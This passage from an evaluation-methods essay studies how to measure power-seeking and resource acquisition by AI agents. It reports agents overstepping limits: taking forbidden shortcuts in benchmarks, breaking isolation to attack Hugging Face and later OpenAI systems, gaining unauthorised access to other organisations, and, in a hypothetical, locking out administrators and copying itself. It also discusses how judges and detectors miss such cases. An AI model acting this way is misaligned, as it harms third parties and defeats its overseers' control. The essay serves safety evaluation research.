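| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 1.54% | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.03% | 0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% | 0.005 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% | 0.78% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8% | 0.28% | 0.037 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The overall rate is a poor guide to which model acquires the most resources. The model with the most flags had one of the lowest scores for resource acquisition, and GPT-5 mini had by far the highest score but few flags. Azarm and colleagues don't explain this. The judge could give partial scores, so GPT-5 mini may have done many slightly excessive things that were too minor to be flagged.

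Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate may reflect confusion more than power-seeking. The model could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing a task it sometimes guessed what the next one involved and started on it, installing tools along the way. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flags to hallucination. Their correction can't remove this problem, because it assumes that the judge's false-positive rate is the same for every model.

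The correction also assumes that the judge missed no cases. The reviewers checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged and agreed with it every time, then checked an unstated number of others with the same result. The first 51 alone are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7%, or about 157 missed cases among the 2,749 unflagged tasks, compared with 40 confirmed cases. Azarm and colleagues also instructed a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. The judge can therefore recognise blatant cases, but the ordinary runs are likely to contain subtler ones.

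Azarm and colleagues set out to measure the gap between the resources an agent acquired and what it needed, but they report only rates and judges' scores. Tu and Tu (2026) quantify the excess in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They define in advance how much authority is sufficient for each task, score each run for the authority the agent used beyond that, and train a small model to keep the score low. The score doesn't measure what else the agent could have done with the excess authority.

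### Reports from developers

AI developers also publish findings about their own models, but few isolate resource acquisition. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the incentives in the model's training. An early version of the model read about how each reinforcement learning environment was implemented and rated it for incentives to seek power or influence the wider world. One factor in the rating was whether gaining resources would help an agent earn more reward. The rating repeatedly failed for 0.3% of environments, which staff checked by hand. None of the others scored above 18 out of 100. Staff also reviewed every environment that scored above 5 and found nothing concerning.

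This is close to asking whether resources would raise attainable value during training. But the answer is a model's opinion, not a measurement, and it concerns what training might encourage rather than what the model does. The same report found no consistent goals that would motivate power-seeking, but described it as somewhat plausible that the model would launch an unmonitored copy of itself to get around permissions or rate limits on a task.

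#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the agents' messages and reasoning, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

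The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. The investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation.

The incident is hard to express as a rate because the 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board but at most 7% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The attackers were also not independent cases, since agents gave each other tasks and shared what they found. A benchmark that treats every run as a separate trial cannot represent this dependence well.

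Measured by attainable value, the message board may have given the agents much more than the attack did. The board let each agent work with hundreds of others. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so an agent that found the board could do more even before it attacked anything. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented this check and that the agents could already have passed without the attack. If so, the attack did not raise the score they could get, although agents that believed in the check would have considered it valuable.

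#### Later tests and discoveries

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test does not measure what the model gains from these violations. A model might also avoid them because it recognises that it is being tested.

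In its own review of cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, in which Claude also had internet access. A count of real incidents is therefore a minimum, even when the counting rules are clear.

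### Why the rates are hard to compare

The three recent benchmarks give overall rates of about 54%, 5% and 1%, but they involve different models, acts and opportunities. They also differ in ways that affect how reliable each rate is.

| | InstrumentalEval | Instrumental Choices | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Written answers to described scenarios | Working tools, short tasks, no live users | Working Linux computer, ten tasks in a row |
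| Prompting toward the behaviour | Strong: the scenarios are designed to elicit it | Little: the prompt doesn't mention the shortcut | None directly, but half of the runs include a threat of termination |
| Awareness of being tested | The new version doesn't measure it | 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs | Researchers looked for signs but give no count |
| Reliability of grading | Two AI graders agreed on 69% of OLMo-3's responses | Transcripts supported 83 of 86 positives | People upheld 40 of 51 flags |

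The last two benchmarks seem much more informative about deployed agents than the first, because the agent can acquire resources but isn't told to, and it can complete its task without doing so. They are still simplified, since nobody outside the test loses anything when an agent takes credits.

The low figure for test awareness is only partly reassuring. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' messages and readable summaries of their reasoning for signs that the agents suspected a test. In ten of the 11 clear cases, the agent didn't take the shortcut, and in one it wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test. The count would miss agents that recognised the test without mentioning it.

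Checking the state of the environment is more reliable than asking a model to grade a response, but it still produces errors. A review of the 86 positive cases by three AI models found no evidence of a deliberate shortcut in three of them. In two of those three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had apparently only read a file, but its command contained a word that the scoring program associated with writing. Neither this review nor the one for Azarm and colleagues covers cases that the scorer missed as thoroughly as those it flagged.

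Despite these differences, agents seem to overstep more often when they can't easily finish a task legitimately. Agents in Instrumental Choices took forbidden shortcuts most often when the official procedure could not work. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. In SysAdmin, the flag rate was 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20, but this is the weakest evidence of the three because unnecessary actions themselves take extra turns. Together, the results suggest that evaluators will learn more by including tasks an agent can't legitimately finish than by telling it how much is at stake. But counting what agents do on such tasks doesn't show why they do it.

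### Counting acts compared with measuring value

A hypothetical version of the budget task shows how the two kinds of measurement differ. An agent has 1,000 credits and needs 1,500 to keep its services running. The evaluator lists 20 possible goals, which cost from 500 to 10,000 credits in steps of 500. The agent can achieve any one goal it can afford, so it starts with two of the 20 goals (10%) within reach.

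| What happens | Forbidden acts | Goals within reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes 500 credits from another team | 1 | 15% |
| The agent takes 9,000 credits from another team | 1 | 100% |
| The finance department approves an extra 9,000 credits | 0 | 100% |
| The agent tries to take 9,000 credits and fails | 0 or 1 | 10% |
| The agent saves a password that allows unlimited transfers | 0, unless it is on the list | 100% |

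Attainable value distinguishes the first two rows. An agent that takes exactly what its task needs gains little for other purposes, and may gain nothing after paying for its services. An agent that takes eighteen times as much keeps a large surplus. A scorer that checks only whether an unauthorised transfer succeeded gives both agents the same result.

The other advantage of attainable value, shown in the last row, is that it can reveal resources nobody thought to list. In Instrumental Choices, the scorer for the training job checks whether the agent successfully used an unauthorised account. An agent that saved the account's password for later but submitted the job properly would apparently pass. SysAdmin's judge has more freedom to notice that the agent saved the password, but it has to recognise why this matters from the transcript. Running the agent from the points before and after it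 saved the password would show whether the password helps, as long as some of the test goals need money.

Attainable value is the same whether an agent takes 9,000 credits or receives them with approval, because the agent can do equally much in both cases. Whether it was entitled to the credits depends on the organisation's rules, which a measure of ability doesn't include. A count of unapproved transfers is therefore more useful to someone who has to decide whether an agent broke a policy. The count is also easier to check, because two people can look at the same transfer record, whereas an estimate of attainable value depends on the choice of goals, skill level and baseline.

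Failed attempts are another reason to count acts. An agent that tries to take 9,000 credits and gets an error message has gained nothing, but its operator would want to know about the attempt. A judge that reads the commands can flag it, while a check of only the final state can miss it. The scorers for the budget and training-job tasks in Instrumental Choices count an act only if it succeeds.

Counting is also much cheaper than measuring attainable value. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that all 1,680 of their runs would cost about $300 to repeat, or 18 cents each. The earlier comparison of the website agent with and without its password took 800 runs for a single acquisition, which would cost $143 at the same price per run. Measuring attainable value before and after every run in the benchmark would take 1.3 million runs and cost about $240,000.

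None of the tests covered here reports both the number of forbidden acts and the resulting change in attainable value. Tu and Tu's score for excess privilege and SysAdmin's intended measure of excess resources would add how much an agent acquired, but not how useful the acquisition was. Song and colleagues' EELMA scores for individual logins measure influence rather than attainable reward.

An evaluator could combine the two in Instrumental Choices because its environments run in containers, which are isolated software environments that can be copied. Applying the earlier before-and-after comparison to each of the 86 shortcuts, with 800 runs per shortcut, would cost about $12,000. For another $14,000, the evaluator could also compare copies from the start and end of 100 randomly chosen runs without a detected shortcut, which might reveal acquisitions that the scorer was not designed to find.

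## Deciding whether a measured gain was power-seeking

Even if an evaluator finds that an action increased what the website agent can achieve, the agent may have taken it for some reason other than gaining power. A useful first step is to compare the gain for the agent's assigned task with the average gain over many goals. The task score stands in for the agent's own goal, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

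| | Many-goal measure rises | Many-goal measure stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Own-goal measure rises | The agent buys server time that its task needs | The agent gets access to the program that grades its work |
| Own-goal measure stays the same | The agent saves an administrator password that its task doesn't need | The agent tidies a log, or tries to take something and fails |

Server time helps with the task and with most other goals. Any competent agent would buy some, so the purchase alone is weak evidence of power-seeking. The amount is more informative. If the task needs 10 hours and the agent buys 200, the extra 190 hours add only to the many-goal measure.

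An agent that can read its grader's answers will score higher, but the answers are of little use for anything else. This is cheating, so its operator should care about it, even though the agent's general ability has hardly changed. The result depends on the chosen goals, since both measures would rise if the same program graded all of them. An agent may also gain a lot of access while pursuing a narrow goal. In the July 2026 incident, for example, agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn about a scorer.

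The unneeded password is the most suspicious of these gains because the task doesn't explain it. There are innocent explanations, such as an installation program that stores the password by default. A worse explanation is that the agent has a goal other than its task and the password helps with that goal.

### Checking the agent's reasons

Five questions help separate these explanations. They work best together, because an agent's behavior can look suspicious on any one of them for an innocent reason.

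To test whether the task required the resource, the evaluator can rerun it in a copy of the environment where the resource is unavailable. If the agent succeeds as often as before, it didn't need the resource. The agent may still have reasonably believed it did, so the evaluator should also look at what the agent knew when it acted. For example, saving a password before reading the instructions is more excusable than saving it after the work is finished.

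Authorisation is a poor guide to an agent's motive for taking a resource, because an agent can ask politely for far more than it needs or break a rule it never read. Taking something despite a known prohibition is better evidence of motive, since the agent accepts a risk to get it. Tarsney proves that if a position improves an agent's prospects whatever the agent wants, an agent that maximises expected utility will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. An evaluator could therefore vary how much the agent must risk or give up to get a resource. An agent that takes a password it comes across while working gives up nothing, while one that spends 20 commands searching for a password has less time for its task.

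The most direct test of motive is whether the behaviour stops when the resource stops helping. The agent that moves to a large server because of step four of its instructions will still move if the large server is no faster, and will stop if someone deletes step four. An agent that wants the extra capacity will move even without step four, but only if the large server is faster. In Instrumental Choices, agents rarely took a permitted shortcut once it was useless, so they had probably taken it because it was useful. The language model that picked up useless keys was more likely acting from habit or misunderstanding.

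*Does the agent keep the resource afterwards?* An agent that borrowed credits for a task can return the surplus, and one that created an account can close it. An agent that doesn't may just be careless, so the evaluator needs to compare this with how it handles other cleanup. Carelessness is a less likely explanation if the agent deletes its temporary files but keeps a password it acquired.

*Does the behaviour recur under different goals?* If the agent saves the password on only one task, the reason probably has to do with that task. If it does so on many unrelated tasks, the evaluator should combine this result with the test of usefulness. An agent that values access for what it makes possible would save the password under many goals, but only when the password works. If the agent saves it whether or not it works, the agent may be acting out of habit or may want access for its own sake.

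The last combination could be tested for about $72. Ten tasks in two versions, one with a working password and one with an expired password, would take 400 runs at 20 runs per version of each task, and each run would cost 18 cents if the cost is the same as in Instrumental Choices. The agent must be able to tell that the password has expired, or the two versions will look the same to it.

### When the best action has less POWER

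These checks are needed because an agent that chose the option with more POWER may not have chosen it for the POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the action with more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other.

A constructed world with three resting places, A, B and C, has the same figures. Going north takes the agent to A, where it can stay or move on to B. Going north-east takes it to B, where it can stay or move on to C but can't return to A. Each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is extremely close to 1, so where the agent settles matters far more than how it gets there.

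From A, the agent can settle at the best of three places, which is worth 3/4 on average. From B, it can settle at the best of two, which is worth 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER. But each place is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and going north is the best choice only when the favourite is A, because passing through A wastes a step if the favourite is B or C.

The two measures disagree because POWER reflects the size of each advantage, while the probability of being optimal reflects only how often each action is best. When north is better, it is better by 1/4 per step on average, but when north-east is better, it saves only a single step, which is worth almost nothing to such a patient agent. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

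Each agent that goes north in this world knows that it wants A and will stay there without ever using the route to B, so it isn't seeking options. An agent would have a reason to value the extra option if it didn't yet know which place it preferred and expected to find out after its first move. An observer who sees only the move north can't tell the two kinds of agent apart.

POWER and optimality agree more often at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final situations. If one set contains a copy of the other, Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will do at least as well by choosing the larger set. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The example with three places is not a fork, because the agent can reach B and C either way. For the website agent, a password it could look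 up again at any time is like the detour through A. If the password disappears for good when the session ends, the choice is more like a fork, so we should expect agents with many different goals to save it.

### What to expect before measuring

An evaluator interpreting a gain should also consider how common power-seeking is among similar agents. Several researchers have tried to work this out from theory, but they disagree about how much theory can establish.

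Krakovna and Kramar's result on shutdown gives the most specific prediction. If a trained agent has one place it can reach and keep returning to, staying on is the better choice under at least half of the goals compatible with its training. With nine such places the share is at least 90%, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

The proof relies on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once, while it can collect the rewards of the other places repeatedly. Any goal that favours shutdown must therefore give it a higher reward than any of these places. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of the places produces a goal that favours staying on, so each place adds another such goal. A place counts only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. For example, a place that the agent first reaches on its tenth step and never leaves counts at a discount rate of 0.9,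 but not at 0.8.

Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their simplifying assumptions are to hold, including the assumption that no reward is negative. The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely seems the hardest to defend, because training methods probably make some more likely than others. The result also concerns shutdown, so the evaluator can't use it to estimate how often an agent will save a password.

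Tarsney is more cautious about prediction but proves a stronger result for some choices. If one option widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about in every direction, as more money might, an agent with randomly generated goals will choose it with probability 1. He thinks this answers the objection that it is a tautology to call power useful, partly because it implies that agents will take risks for power.

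The prediction can fail under a looser definition of power. In one of his examples, an agent that goes up gets a 1/2 chance of a first outcome and a 1/3 chance of a second. If it goes down, it can choose between chances of 1/3 and 1/2, or 1/6 and 2/3. A third outcome has a 1/6 chance whatever the agent does. Going down offers more options, including one that swaps the two chances it would get by going up. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and agents that prefer the second go down and choose the 2/3 chance. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, both are equally likely. No agent strictly prefers the extra option, 1/3 and 1/2, because it is a compromise between the other two.

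Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with complete control could bring about anything it could have brought about before, so more control is better for almost any goal. But how much an agent should risk to gain control depends on its goal. In a hypothetical case, ten outcomes are equally likely unless the agent gambles. If the gamble succeeds, the agent can choose the outcome, and if it fails, the agent gets one it dislikes. An agent that wants only one of the ten should gamble if its chance of success is above 10%, while an agent that is happy with any of nine should gamble only if its chance is above 90%.

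#### The case against the theorems

The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad doubt that results like these support a strong expectation of power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, but most of the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices. He summarises Gallow's results as showing that, without such assumptions, we can expect agents only to keep their options open, preserve their current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Tarsney reports that Gallow doesn't count these tendencies as power-seeking.

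The theorem that deals most directly with resources comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Thorstad explains that their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and tries to maximise the regions' total value. It doesn't mind draining a region it doesn't care about, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more value elsewhere. He objects that the conclusion depends on the agent's trade-offs, so the theorem can't show that an agent with moral concerns would take what people need. He also points out that theorems about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open are not about gaining power.

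Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial reply, since they exclude goals that conflict with the agent's training. Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that designers may find it hard to choose a goal that avoids bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that someone has to argue for this difficulty, not assume it.

In his later paper, Thorstad distinguishes how far agents will go to gain resources or power. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and almost none try to rule the world. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but it wouldn't disempower anyone as a result. He also doubts that capable language models will misunderstand their goals as badly as simpler systems have. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused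 on moral grounds. It also explained why an agent that earns points by opening chests shouldn't hoard keys.

Those conversations are weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can explain a mistake and still make it. GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent language model, did pick up useless keys when it had to act. But Thorstad's main point still holds, because picking up a surplus key is very far from attempting world domination. An evaluator studying surplus passwords doesn't need to settle that larger question. Wages and bank robberies are closer in scale to what the evaluator is studying, and at that scale, measured rates for similar agents and tasks are a better guide than any of the theorems.

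#### Is the prediction clear enough to test?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further than Thorstad. He thinks people have used the term so vaguely that it may never have yielded any meaningful predictions, and he suspects that no definition could fix this. He thinks even the best reading he can find describes AI behaviour poorly. He also criticises how people applied the idea to the Hugging Face attack.

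Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) had taken the opposite view in August, calling the attack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than its author had thought possible. Both views have some merit. People had long predicted that agents would break into other machines to pursue their goals, but that prediction left much unspecified. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that even she, one of the investigators, had expected a few agents rather than hundreds working together.

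Arepo's complaint applies better to informal forecasts than to the theorems, whose definitions are exact. However, few real choices satisfy the theorems' conditions, as Tarsney concedes about his own strictest definitions. For a single kind of agent, an evaluator can still make a falsifiable prediction that the agent will acquire a certain resource under many different goals and will stop when the resource no longer helps. The results of Instrumental Choices support the second half of this prediction. They would have counted against it if agents had taken the useless shortcut as often as the useful one.

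### Power-seeking that gains nothing

Most of this theory assumes that an agent seeks power because power would help it. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) suggests that a model might instead acquire a tendency to seek power from reinforcement learning or from the character it adopts, without working out that power would be useful. Such a model might be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a particular hack serves a larger plan. It could then take dangerous actions as part of a plan with no plausible chance of success.

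Suppose the website agent decides to take over its company's hosting. It locks out every administrator and copies itself to a second server. An hour later, the hosting provider restores the administrators' access, deletes the copy and suspends the agent. The agent could achieve 30% of the test goals before the attempt and can achieve none now. Comparing the start and end of the run therefore shows a loss of power, even though the agent attempted a takeover.

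An evaluator who measured attainable value after every step might notice a temporary rise while the agent controlled the servers, but would miss the attempt if its first step failed. As with other failed attempts, it is better to count the acts and record the harm they do. The test of usefulness could also mislead, since an agent attracted to power might keep trying to get a resource after it had stopped helping. That result would rule out a sound plan to gain power, but not the attraction.

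Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from agents that seek power rationally, because those agents would wait until they had a reasonable chance of success. He recommends more attention to option control, which means limiting what an agent can do. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, sees the same weakness as a protection. williawa argues that current AIs are safe largely because they are relatively bad at reasoning that can't be checked by experiment or proof, and that improving this reasoning would bring coherent scheming closer. The two views are compatible, since an agent with poor judgment may be unable to form a good plan for taking power but still act on a bad one.

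### Alarm, screen or proof

Rare behaviour is hard to detect reliably, even with a good measure. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator checks 1,000 runs, ten of which (1%) involve excess acquisition. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags nine real cases and about 50 of the other 990 runs, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. The table also includes two rates from Instrumental Choices, where agents took forbidden shortcuts 2% of the time when the official procedure worked and 17.6% of the time when it was blocked. Not all of those shortcuts were acquisitions, so the rates serve only as plausible values.

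| Share of runs with excess acquisition | Correct flags per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 17.6% | 158 | 41 | 79% |

Two evaluators who agree about the detector can still interpret the same flag differently if their prior expectations differ. One may expect excess acquisition in 1% of runs and the other in 17.6%. Measured rates on similar tasks can narrow that disagreement.

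The detector is useful as an alarm if responding to it causes little disruption. Holding back a new password until a person approves it would delay about 50 runs because of false alarms to catch nine real cases, which may be acceptable. Shutting down the agent at every alarm probably wouldn't be acceptable.

The detector works better as a screen. Someone who reviews only the flagged runs reads 59 instead of 1,000 and misses one real case in ten. Only about one in 940 unflagged runs involves excess acquisition, but the missed case might be the worst one, so it makes sense to review some of those runs as well.

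A flag alone can't prove that a run involved excess acquisition. If 1% of runs involve it, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.05% of innocent runs for 95% of its flags to be correct. Confirming that rate would take more than 6,000 innocent runs with no false alarms. The AI judge in SysAdmin did better than the constructed detector, wrongly flagging only about 0.4% of innocent tasks. But it checked for suspicious acts, whereas a detector based on attainable value would also react to every large purchase that a task needed.

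Running a second detector on the flagged runs helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about eight correct flags and two or three false alarms, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Repeating the same before-and-after comparison would help less, because it removes random errors but flags the needed purchases again. The evaluator has to remove those by checking what the task required. The remaining cases are excess acquisitions, but to find out whether the agent took the password for what it could do with it, the evaluator still has to offer the agent one that doesn't work.
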